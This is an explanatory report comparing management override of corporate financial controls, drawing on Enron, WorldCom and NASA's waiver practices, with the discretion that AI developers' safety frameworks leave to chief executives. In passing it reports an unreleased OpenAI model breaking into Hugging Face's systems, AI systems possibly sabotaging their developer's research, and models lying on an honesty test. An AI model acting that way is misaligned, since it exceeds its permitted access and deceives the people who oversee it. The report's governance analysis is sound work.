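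A compensating control may prevent a deficiency from being a material weakness if it covers the same gap in enough detail to catch a material misstatement. For example, the audit committee might review every large entry that the finance director makes. Several small deficiencies that affect the same account can also amount to a material weakness together.

Under the rule, a company with one serious gap gets the same opinion as a company with hardly any working controls. It also covers only the date of management's assessment, so a company that corrects a weakness in time may receive a clean opinion. Managers cannot get a clean opinion by withholding evidence, though, because an auditor whose work is restricted must withdraw or decline to give an opinion.

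### How well do the tests work?

The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* (2025), a staff paper for firms that audit smaller listed companies, reported that inspectors were still finding many deficiencies in journal-entry testing. Some auditors had not checked that the list of entries was complete. Others had set criteria for suspicious entries but tested none of the entries that met them, or tested only some without a good reason. In 2025 the PCAOB reviewed 103 audits of brokers and dealers. According to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026), deficiency rates had fallen overall, but journal entries were among the three areas with the most deficiencies.

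Inspection results for large firms have improved. The usual measure is the share of inspected audits in which the PCAOB believes the firm gave its opinion without sufficient appropriate evidence. Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Spotlight on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) reported that this share fell sizably in 2024, including at the Big Four, the largest accounting firms. PCAOB staff suggested that more face-to-face work, better training and closer supervision might explain the decline. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) still listed audits of internal control as an area of recurring deficiencies.

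The Big Four's PCAOB inspection results improved again in 2025, by a margin that CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True* (2026) called "remarkable". Fewer findings could mean better audits or less demanding inspections, and the rates alone cannot show which. *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, from the profession's Center for Audit Quality, cautions that inspection findings are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm's performance.

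Even if every auditor followed the standards, inspections would not show what share of overrides the tests catch, because nobody knows how many occur. In ACFE's survey, outside auditors found at most about one fraud in twenty. This is weak evidence against the tests, since most cases in the survey were thefts, and many were probably too small to be material to the accounts. The tests may also deter some frauds, which a survey of detected fraud would not count. An executive who expects the auditor to ask for the documents behind every large, late entry may decide not to make a false one.

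## Which controls above management counter override in ordinary companies?

Outside auditors work at a company for part of the year and look mainly at its accounts. The rest of the time, the directors and the staff who report to them are best placed to restrain senior executives. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) gives the most detailed advice on how to do this in its override guide for audit committees, the groups of independent directors that oversee financial reporting.

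### The AICPA's advice to audit committees

The AICPA made minor changes to the 2005 guide in 2016. The updated text appears in the Inland Empire Utilities Agency's *Audit Committee Package* (2017), which the internal auditors of this public water district in California compiled for its board. The guide has no official force. It opens with an imaginary company, ControlCo, where the chairman of the audit committee learns that last year's revenue and profit may have been overstated, although managers and auditors had both declared the controls effective. The AICPA recommends six actions in response.

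Directors on the audit committee, like auditors, should start from scepticism and set aside what they believe about the executives' integrity, because the AICPA says override is most often the work of "good executives gone bad" and not of habitual cheats. It cites no study for this, but if it is right, an executive's good record is little evidence of what he will do in a bad year.

Directors also need to understand the business well enough to tell a normal reaction to poor results from an abnormal one. A company short of profit may legitimately delay spending, cut prices or hire more salespeople. The AICPA concedes that the line between legitimate and illegitimate reactions is not always clear, especially where estimates are involved. It suggests that directors challenge unrealistic budgets before they give anyone a reason to falsify results.

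The third action is for the directors to discuss, at least partly without managers present, how someone could falsify the company's figures and what might tempt them to. They should hear everyone's ideas before ranking them, since a dominant member's first suggestions tend to steer a group. The fourth is to judge executives against the company's code of conduct, with the help of staff surveys. If few employees know the code, managers have probably not promoted it, and employees are less likely to report breaches.

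The last two actions change what information reaches the directors. The company should have a confidential hotline, and every complaint about a senior manager should go directly and unfiltered to the audit committee. The committee should also build a network of sources beyond senior management, including the internal and outside auditors, the directors who set executive pay, the company's lawyers, the personnel department and the heads of business units. If these sources give conflicting accounts, somebody may have overridden a control. The AICPA thinks that managers one or two levels below the top are the most likely to know. At WorldCom, people at about that level refused to make the false entries, but no director was asking them questions. The AICPA admits that such conversations are difficult to hold without signalling mistrust of the executives.

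ASIS International's *Tips for Tightening Fraud Controls* (2006) blamed huge fraud losses on boards that deferred to managers and did not investigate overrides. Timothy Hedley of KPMG's forensic practice said at the time that some of the largest American companies had begun explicitly requiring their audit committees to look for overrides.

### Independent directors

The board can dismiss the chief executive, but outside directors work part-time and depend on managers for most of what they know. To address this, the water district's audit committee charter gives the committee's two members unrestricted access to records and staff, and lets them order special investigations and hire their own advisers. They also have an outside financial expert, who has no vote.

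The evidence that independent directors prevent fraud is mixed. In a 1996 study, Mark Beasley compared 75 companies that had published fraudulent accounts with 75 similar companies that had not. Outsiders held about half of the board seats at the fraud companies and nearly two thirds at the others. Whether a company had an audit committee made no significant difference. Researchers commissioned by COSO made a similar comparison for 1998–2007 and found few differences between the boards of fraud companies and those of their peers. One possible reason is that most listed companies had by then appointed enough outsiders to look independent on paper, so counting them no longer separated strong boards from weak ones. Neither study could show that a board's makeup affects the risk of fraud, since an executive who intends to falsify accounts may prefer a friendly board.

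### Internal audit

Internal auditors are in the company all year, know its systems and can examine its records themselves. WorldCom's internal auditors found the false entries this way. But an executive who sets their budget, decides what they may examine or can dismiss them can also stop them. The AICPA therefore wants internal auditors to report primarily to the audit committee. The committee should have the final say on dismissing or transferring senior internal auditors, and should speak privately with the head of internal audit at every meeting. The AICPA also suggests that the committee ask what internal audit does specifically about override.

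The water district's committee appraises its head of internal audit, recommends her pay to the board, and reviews any restriction on what her staff may see. When managers decline to carry out an audit recommendation because they consider the remaining risk acceptable, the committee must evaluate whether that judgement is reasonable and advise the board, whose directors can disagree with the managers.

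There is some evidence that good internal audit helps. In a 2015 study using confidential data on internal audit departments, accounting researcher Matthew Ege found that management misconduct was less likely at companies with better departments, even after he controlled for the quality of the board, the audit committee and the outside auditor. This is only an association, like ACFE's figures on surprise audits.

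### Reporting channels

An employee who has seen an override can report it without waiting for an audit. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied all reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and worked out who had first brought each one to light. There were 216 cases, according to Whistleblower Network News' *University of Chicago researcher finds whistleblowers are best detectors of fraud* (2010). Employees exposed 17%, more than any other group, and the SEC exposed 6.6%. Journalists and industry regulators also uncovered many. In an earlier draft, Dyck and colleagues reported that people with an explicit duty to detect fraud had found only 35% of the cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and slightly more than half afterwards.

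Employees who exposed these frauds usually suffered for it. Among those whose names became public, 82% said that their employer had dismissed them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Employees who reported fraud against the government had more to gain, because an American law lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills, compared with 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the rewards increased frivolous suits, and recommended extending them to corporate fraud in general. In 2010, Congress created a similar reward in the Dodd-Frank Act, which entitles people who report securities violations to the SEC to receive between 10% and 30% of large penalties.

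These results cover employees who reported outside the company as well as those who reported within it. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) studies internal channels, using records of nearly two million reports from over 1,000 listed American companies. The records came from NAVEX Global, which sells hotline systems and so has a commercial interest in the findings. They included the category and handling of each report but not its text.

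| Subject of the report | Share |
|---|---|
| Personnel matters, such as harassment and discrimination | 54.9% |
| Business integrity, such as bribery and falsified records | 15.7% |
| Misuse of company assets | 11.8% |
| Workplace safety | 8.1% |
| Accounting and finance | 0.7% |
| Unclassified | 8.7% |

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act required audit committees to set up channels for accounting complaints, but such complaints came to roughly 14,000, or about 14 per company over some fifteen years. Their share of all reports fell further after 2010, when the SEC began offering rewards. A hotline may therefore receive very few reports about the kind of override the law was meant to address, and an audit committee that reads only the totals could easily overlook them.

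Companies whose employees used internal whistleblowing systems more had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), which describes an earlier version of the study, reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in use was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements over the next three years. That increase is roughly the difference between an average company and one with more use than five in six companies. Stubben and Welch conclude that many reports are a good sign, because managers learn of problems in time to fix them. Well-run companies might also have both more trusting employees and fewer lawsuits, although the researchers controlled for other differences between companies.

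The finding is also about managers who want to know of problems, whereas in an override the manager is the problem and a director needs to hear of it. Companies used their reporting systems less when executives were more entrenched, meaning harder for shareholders to remove, and when accounts relied more on discretionary estimates, which researchers treat as a sign that managers are adjusting profits. The systems therefore seem to be weakest at the companies where override is most likely. Welch told Fox, in *Report on Whistleblower Reporting*, that direct reports could have alerted the board of Wells Fargo, a bank whose staff opened accounts without customers' consent, up to five years before the scandal became public.

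Reports about executives sometimes reach directors. In ACFE's 2016 survey, people who reported someone in upper management most often told the board or audit committee (22.2%), followed by law enforcement or a regulator (20.4%). Still, more than three quarters did not tell the board or audit committee. ACFE suggests that people may avoid telling a direct supervisor because they fear retaliation.

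A company's hotline may not work. Soltes (2020), in *Paper Versus Practice*, contacted the hotlines of nearly 250 companies with enquiries about several kinds of misconduct. At about one company in five, he met an obstacle such as a disconnected telephone line or an e-mail address that rejected his message. The AICPA recommends that internal auditors check whether complaints about senior managers arrive unfiltered. An audit committee can easily test this by submitting a trial complaint about the chief executive.

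The law offers employees some protection from retaliation, but a dismissed employee may have to sue and wait years for compensation. The US Supreme Court held in 2018 that the stronger remedies of the Dodd-Frank Act cover only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who first tells the audit committee, as companies generally prefer, has only the weaker protection of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

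### Pay rules and clawbacks

The other controls make override harder to hide, while pay rules reduce what an executive can gain from it. In a 2011 paper, Mei Feng, Weili Ge, Shuqing Luo and Terry Shevlin found evidence that the chief executive's pay matters more than the chief financial officer's. They compared companies that the SEC had pursued for accounting manipulation with similar companies that it had not. The chief financial officers of the two groups stood to gain about equally from a rise in the share price, but the chief executives of the manipulating companies stood to gain more than their counterparts and had more power within the company. The researchers concluded that the chief financial officers had generally yielded to pressure from the chief executive rather than acted for their own profit, and the SEC's descriptions of the cases supported this reading.

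If so, a company gains little by changing only the finance director's bonus. It also has to limit the chief executive's incentive and give the finance director someone else to turn to. The AICPA advises audit committees to learn how executives' bonuses work. It also suggests that the directors who set pay ask the audit committee about the state of the controls before judging an executive's performance.

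A clawback rule makes a company recover pay it has already given. Since late 2023, companies listed on American exchanges have had to recover bonuses that executives received because of wrong figures in the three years before a correction. Companies must do this even if the executives were not at fault, so no one has to prove intent. But the rule applies only if the company corrects its accounts, and executives who would have to repay their bonuses have a reason to resist a correction.

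Before clawbacks became compulsory, Lilian Chan, Kevin Chen, Tai-Yuan Chen and Yangxin Yu found that companies that adopted them voluntarily later corrected their accounts less often. They later found that executives at such companies relied more on changes to the business itself, such as cutting research spending, to reach their profit targets. Those changes may harm the company but involve no false figures. Clawbacks may therefore reduce false accounting without reducing the pressure that leads to it.

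### A central record of exceptions

Another control is an exceptions register like the pump company's, in which someone outside the executive's chain of command records every departure from the rules in one place. It lets directors see patterns that individual approvals don't show. If one sales director asked for nine of the quarter's twelve exceptions, and seven of those came in the last week, the audit committee has a reason to question her even if every form is in order.

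An executive who overrides a control will not record the override in the register, so internal auditors have to check the register against what happened. Suppose the company shipped 2,000 large orders in the quarter, and the auditors pick 100 at random and ask for the credit report behind each. They find three orders without a report, two of which are missing from the register. This suggests around 40 unrecorded exceptions in the whole quarter, although the sample is small and the true number could be very different. Sampling can reveal repeated overrides but is likely to miss a single one. If the sales director had falsified only one order, the auditors would have had a 5% chance of picking it. To catch a single override, they would do better to examine every large order from the last week of the quarter.

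The benefit of a register also depends on whether the people who approve exceptions have enough information, and enough independence, to refuse.

### Enron's waiver, 1999

The code of conduct at Enron, an American energy company, barred officers from profiting from a business that dealt with the company unless the chairman found that this would not harm Enron's interests. In 1999 the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, proposed to run investment partnerships that would buy assets from Enron, which meant negotiating against his own employer. In June the board endorsed the chairman's finding that the first partnership would do no harm, and in October it did the same for a second, much larger one.

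The directors required the chief accounting officer and the chief risk officer to approve each deal, and committees of the board to review the deals every year. After the scheme collapsed, a committee of directors led by William Powers, a law school dean who had joined the board to investigate, found that the officers had not examined the deals rigorously and that the board's reviews had been too brief and superficial to serve their purpose. It estimated that Fastow had made at least $30 million. Directors had asked in 2000 for a review of what he was earning. According to a US Senate inquiry, the chairman of the compensation committee asked a company executive twice for the figures, did not get them, and dropped the matter.

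In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, a vice president at Enron, warned the chairman, Kenneth Lay, that the company might collapse in a wave of accounting scandals. Lay referred her concerns to Enron's usual law firm, which had worked on some of the transactions. The firm advised that a wider inquiry was unnecessary. Enron filed for bankruptcy in December.

Fastow asked openly, the board had the authority to agree, and the minutes recorded its decision, all of which normally mark legitimate intervention. His purpose was not legitimate, but the directors were poorly placed to judge it because they relied on him and his colleagues for the facts. Approval from above is therefore a control only if the approver has its own source of information and is prepared to act on it. Enron's directors could have demanded the partnerships' accounts as a condition of the waiver.

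### NASA's waiver authority after 2003

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its seven crew members. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. The design requirements did not allow such debris, but foam had come off on earlier flights without disaster, and managers had gradually come to treat it as a maintenance issue. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also counted 3,233 waivers for parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. NASA had left more than a third of them unreviewed for ten years. It had a record of its exceptions, but nobody independent enough of the programme was using that record to force decisions.

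The investigators found that the managers who could grant a waiver were also responsible for schedule and budget. They recommended an independent technical authority that would set technical standards, be the only body able to waive them, and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

NASA made its chief engineer the technical authority, and he gave named engineers written warrants to make decisions about particular systems. Within about two years a new administrator, Michael Griffin, replaced this with a broader arrangement that still exists in outline. Engineering, safety and medical officers each have a reporting line to headquarters separate from the programme managers', and a disagreement can go up to the administrator.

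NASA's process for handling safety objections was tested in June 2006, when its chief engineer and head of safety recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might come off another part of the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, decided to launch and explained his reasons publicly. The two officials put their objections on record but did not appeal, because the crew could have taken shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle had been damaged. Discovery returned safely in July.

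The safe return does not show that Griffin was right, since most flights with loose foam had also returned safely. But the arrangement meant that the programme managers could no longer settle the question among themselves, and that the person who accepted the risk did so under his own name, with the objections in writing. It did not bind the administrator, whereas the investigators had in mind a technical authority whose refusal would stand.

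The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without another loss, but this is weak evidence that the reforms worked. At the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, NASA would have had about a two-in-three chance of completing those 22 flights without a loss.

### How strong the evidence is

Reporting channels have the best support. Dyck and colleagues, Stubben and Welch, and ACFE used different data and all found that employees supply information that formal checks miss. This evidence is stronger for fraud in general than for override by a chief executive, and none of it is experimental. Internal audit and clawbacks are associated with better outcomes, though clawbacks may push executives towards other ways of reaching a target. Studies of board independence have conflicting results, probably because the number of outside directors is a poor measure of what they know or are willing to do.

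The case for central registers and independent waiver authorities rests on reasoning and a few examples. Nobody appears to have compared organisations that have them with similar ones that do not. The reasoning is fairly strong for the limited claim that they let someone other than the executive responsible see departures from controls. Whether that person then stops a bad decision depends on who appointed them and what they can find out for themselves. Enron's directors, for example, had the formal power to refuse but did not use it.

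## Where do AI safety frameworks leave decisions to leaders' discretion?

At several large AI developers, the safety framework lets the chief executive decide whether to release a model. He can therefore overrule colleagues' objections without deceiving anyone, whereas the pump company's sales director had to deceive a clerk to get round the credit rule. The extent of his discretion depends on the exact clauses, which companies revise often.

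Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's equivalent, the *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), dates from 15 April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI added a *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit new rules in California and the European Union, and said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was rewriting Version 2, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another seemed close to a critical level of cyberattack ability. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all issued or revised frameworks during 2025 and may have changed them since.

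### Who accepts the remaining risk

Anthropic's policy centres on a Risk Report, which the company must publish every three to six months. Staff specialists draft the report, assessing the dangers of the company's models and the safeguards against them. Colleagues criticise the draft, and trusted outsiders usually do too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on the plans that follow from it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards.

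The report must explain whether the benefits of going ahead justify the risks. Apart from a few scenarios that concern competitors, the policy sets no level of risk at which the two officials have to stop. Risk Reports do not accompany each release, but Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it judges that a model used only internally poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days from that judgement to publish an analysis. In the next Risk Report, it must assess whether the decision to use that model still looks reasonable. This resembles an auditor's look-back at last year's estimates, except that the company reviews its own decision.

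Under Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. They may decide without the group, so its members cannot block a release by delaying their advice. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Anthropic's policy creates no such advisory group.

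Microsoft's 2025 framework gives the final decision to executive officers or their delegates, and Google DeepMind's gives it to the appropriate corporate governance body. At all four companies, the people who accept the risk usually belong to management or to bodies that management set up. A chief executive who accepts the risk is also responsible for revenue and release dates. The Columbia investigators objected to this combination of duties at NASA.

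### Who says what the rules mean

Anthropic's policy gives the Responsible Scaling Officer responsibility for "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The officer also approves development and release decisions, oversees the policy's resources, proposes changes to it and receives reports of possible breaches. An accountant would normally want to separate some of these duties.

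The policy has some safeguards against a self-serving officer. Staff can report a breach to at least one executive who does not work under the officer, and complaints about the officer's own conduct must go to at least one board member. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, though not whether its decisions were good. But the policy does not require the officer to log or publish interpretations, so outsiders may see the result of an interpretation without learning that the policy could be read another way.

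Many of the duties depend on words that are open to interpretation, such as "significantly" and "major". Anthropic limits this discretion in one case. If a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, and the public version is "significantly redacted", an outside expert must review the full text. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each declare a report significantly redacted, so no one of them can prevent the review by interpreting the phrase narrowly.

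### Thresholds that need a verdict

That arrangement still depends on the company's own decision about whether a model has crossed the threshold. Until 2024, Anthropic's policy relied partly on tests chosen in advance. It now defines thresholds more broadly and leaves the company to argue from the evidence whether a model has crossed them.

Anthropic's automated-research threshold, for example, takes considerable judgement to apply. It is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration", meaning that AI capabilities improve at twice the normal rate. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, which together make a ninefold gain. At double the rate, a company would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 ×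 9).

Somebody has to estimate the normal rate, including what progress would have been without AI's help. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and likely that the trend would bring still faster progress. In July 2026 Anthropic added that the threshold is not crossed if AI merely makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. If progress would have halved without AI tools but the tools kept it at its old pace, it would be twice what it would otherwise have been, and Anthropic would still say that the threshold had not been met. Anthropic reasons that a steady pace gives no strong reason to expect runaway acceleration. That is reasonable, but the addition also rules out one reading under which Anthropic might have crossed the threshold.

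People with access to the same evidence have reached different conclusions. In August 2026 Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article co-credited to a bot, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted text. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards "not crossed".

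On 10 November Anthropic stated, in a filing for its planned share sale, that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build, as its policy permits. Days earlier Ajeya Cotra of METR had written that she thought the company had already met it, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A threshold this hard to apply cannot work like a tripwire. Anthropic (2026) had acknowledged in February that ruling out that an earlier version of the threshold had been met required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

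A precise threshold removes this kind of discretion, although the company still chooses the number. xAI's August 2025 framework allowed a release if the model lied in fewer than half of the cases on a particular honesty test. Anyone with the test could check that, but a model that lied 49% of the time would pass. Companies also choose which dangers to include. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI removed manipulation from its framework in April 2025 and left it to its terms of service. Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks, which Mowshowitz called odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

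### What rivals do

A marginal-risk clause lets a developer take into account what competitors' models already make possible. This is reasonable up to a point, because withholding a model protects few people if an attacker can get the same help from a similar one that anyone can download.

This reasoning causes trouble when every developer uses it. Suppose six companies offer models that would help an attacker equally well, and the attacker needs only one. If any single company withdrew its model, he would use another, so each can truthfully report that it adds almost no risk, even though together they supply all of his help. The reasoning also suits some dangers better than others. Terrorists may be able to get the same advice from a rival's model, but if a company's AI systems sabotage its own research, they create a risk that did not exist before.

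Anthropic's policy requires it to acknowledge significant risks in absolute terms even when it adds little to them. If the company thinks that risk across the industry is high and justifies going ahead "based partly on" the argument that it adds little to that risk, it must publish an analysis of its competitors, the benefits of continuing and its own efforts to warn the public. If the argument plays a "major role", the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. A smaller role requires disclosure but not their approval, and the policy does not specify who decides whether the role is major.

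A separate appendix sets out when competitors' conduct obliges Anthropic to delay:

- It is developing a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one.
- It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and its own safeguards are weaker.

Neither applies if a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic says that it would still "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

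According to Fortune, OpenAI's clause lets the company consider releasing even a model with critical risk if a rival has already released a similar one. Version 2 requires OpenAI to confirm what the rival has done, judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Of these conditions, outsiders can most easily check the public announcement. Meta's 2025 framework built the comparison with other models into its threshold by reserving the critical level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model that only duplicated what others offered would not reach that level, so Meta would have no safeguard to relax. Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that its adoption of its own measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

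### What the verbs commit a company to

Anthropic's policy uses "will" mostly for procedural commitments, such as publishing reports, briefing the trust and giving the full text of each Risk Report to at least 200 employees. It uses weaker terms for how safe the company's models will be. Anthropic "expects" to meet its standards for several dangers but "cannot make guarantees", and it calls the goals in its published safety roadmap "not hard commitments". Stelling and colleagues found similar hedging in most of the twelve frameworks they assessed.

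Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy made firmer commitments. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk "below acceptable levels". According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Since February 2026, the more demanding standards have been recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* concludes that the new version is "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

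Soft goals can still be useful if a company reports on them honestly. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps an archive of completed and changed goals. One goal was for Anthropic to find ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as the outsiders it pays to do the same. Anthropic marked this goal complete in October 2026, ahead of a January 2027 target, based on its own comparison. The archive means that Anthropic cannot quietly drop a goal, but the company still decides for itself whether it has met one.

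OpenAI's critics make a similar complaint about the standard for safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" severe risks. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch called the new text clearly better than the old but objected that it generally did not state how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. Readers therefore cannot say that OpenAI has broken the rule unless its safeguards are plainly hopeless.

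### Who can change the text

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board must approve them after consulting the trust. But the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect, without advance notice. It has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026.

Some of these amendments tightened the limits on leaders' discretion and others loosened them. In April 2026 the trust gained the power to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers. The July version reduced who must receive the full Risk Report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 of them, but it also required the company to disclose that it has made redactions. In November Anthropic was considering another update to preserve human control over the development of new models, according to UA.News'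 *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

| Decision | Anthropic, Version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, Version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting residual risk | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or his delegate |
| Acting without advisers | No standing advisory panel; staff must give feedback | Allowed |
| Interpreting the policy | Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group oversees the framework, but leaders have the final decision |
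| Standard for going ahead | Benefits justify the risks | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Relying on rivals' conduct | Board and trust must approve if it plays a major role | Allowed on stated conditions, including a public announcement |
| Changing the text | Board, after consulting the trust | Leaders, on the advisory group's recommendation |

### Would COSO call it override?

COSO's definition of management override requires an illegitimate purpose, but an executive who sets a safeguard aside may sincerely think the risk is acceptable. She can also set it aside in several ways. Suppose a framework requires safeguards that block 99% of a standard set of test attacks, and a new model's safeguards block 97%. In every row of the table below, the company releases the same model with the same safeguards.

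| Act | What the chief executive does | In COSO's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted discretion | The framework, in a looser version, asks only that she find the safeguards adequate, and she does | Neither override nor intervention, since she followed the procedure |
| Disclosed waiver | She releases the model at 97%, records the exception and her reason, and tells the board | Intervention, if her purpose is legitimate |
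| Reinterpretation | She decides that the rule covers only attacks by ordinary users, of which the safeguards block 99.2% | Depends on her purpose, which the record may not reveal |
| Amendment | She asks the board to lower the requirement to 95%, and it agrees | A change to the control's design, unless she misled the board |
| Concealed bypass | She tells staff to leave out the hardest attacks and report 99% | Override |

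Even if the chief executive honestly believes that nobody would try the hardest attacks, her belief does not excuse the concealed bypass. She has still made compliance look better than it is, as a false tick to help the flooded town would. Her view of the risk is separate from her purpose in reporting it. An open waiver can also serve an illegitimate purpose, as Enron's did.

Reinterpretation is the hardest act to classify because the executive may not know whether she chose her interpretation before or after seeing the result. An investigator could check whether she adopted it before she saw the 97%, whether anyone without a stake in the release agreed with it, and whether she applied it later when it was inconvenient. A mild example occurred in 2024, when Anthropic disclosed that it had replaced some tests named in its policy without amending the text. The company said that the policy was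 ambiguous about whether it had to amend the text, and the next version removed the ambiguity. Because Anthropic disclosed the change, readers could judge its interpretation for themselves.

A framework can also let leaders depart from a safeguard as long as they report the change. Anthropic must keep to the safeguards described in a Risk Report or else "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in a later report. An executive who relaxes a safeguard in February and reports it in June has therefore complied, whereas a stricter rule would have required a waiver in February. The clause gives the public a record, but it may come months too late for anyone to object, and the company decides which deviations are noteworthy.

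COSO's concept of management override therefore covers only a small part of what leaders can do under these frameworks, because the frameworks themselves leave much to leaders' discretion. If a chief executive can satisfy a rule by approving her own plan, she has no need to override it, and in accounting terms the rule has a design weakness. The conflict of interest is much the same as in override, though, because the motives that COSO lists, such as lost market share and a coming share sale, can also affect an honest judgement about residual risk.

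### The developers' case for flexibility

Developers have practical reasons for not writing stricter rules. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and found a few departures from the letter of the policy. One set of evaluations was three days late, which the company said had given its teams time to do them better. It concluded that testing every three months had led staff to favour frequent evaluations over thorough ones, and it extended the interval to six months. It also dropped a required safety margin between current models and the next threshold, because nobody could measure it with confidence. Version 3.4 of the policy calls fixed lists of future controls "overly rigid". These are strong arguments for leaving testing methods flexible, since the methods go out of date quickly, but a framework could do that and still have someone with no stake in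 the release judge the results.

Another claim is that rigid commitments distort risk assessment. If a company must stop work when it crosses a threshold, the people who decide whether it has crossed have a strong reason to find that it has not. Without that automatic penalty, they can be more candid. Anthropic's declaration in November 2026 fits this claim because it came after the company dropped its pledge to pause. But this is a single case, and at least one METR researcher thought the threshold had already been crossed. Profit targets distort accounting estimates in the same way, but companies kept the targets and had outside auditors examine the estimates.

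Anthropic justified the 2026 rewrite mainly by arguing that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the careful ones will lose the chance to do safety research at the frontier. Semafor reported that a board member preferred flexible responses to tying the company "to the mast", and that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The strength of this argument depends on the evidence about what competitors would do, and every developer can make it at the same time, including the careless ones.

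Leaders can also use their discretion to be more careful. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from that month to January, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the decision. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's recent measures as voluntary steps that it hopes "to formalize over time". Version 3.4 of the company's policy, read strictly, did not require the delay, and nothing in it would have stopped the same executives from cutting the delay short.

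## What has happened when leaders bypassed, reread or rewrote commitments?

The best-known disputes over whether AI leaders kept a safety commitment concern OpenAI and Anthropic, partly because both companies publish enough for outsiders to compare their actions with their promises. The oldest dispute, however, concerns an internal rule, and much of the evidence comes from people who have since left the company.

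### OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, 2022–2023

Before OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, it and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review risky releases in advance. Neither company published the board's rules, so outsiders cannot check exactly which releases needed its approval.

In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India without the safety board's prior approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to The New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the test had involved GPT-4, then confirmed it and said the board had approved it only afterwards.

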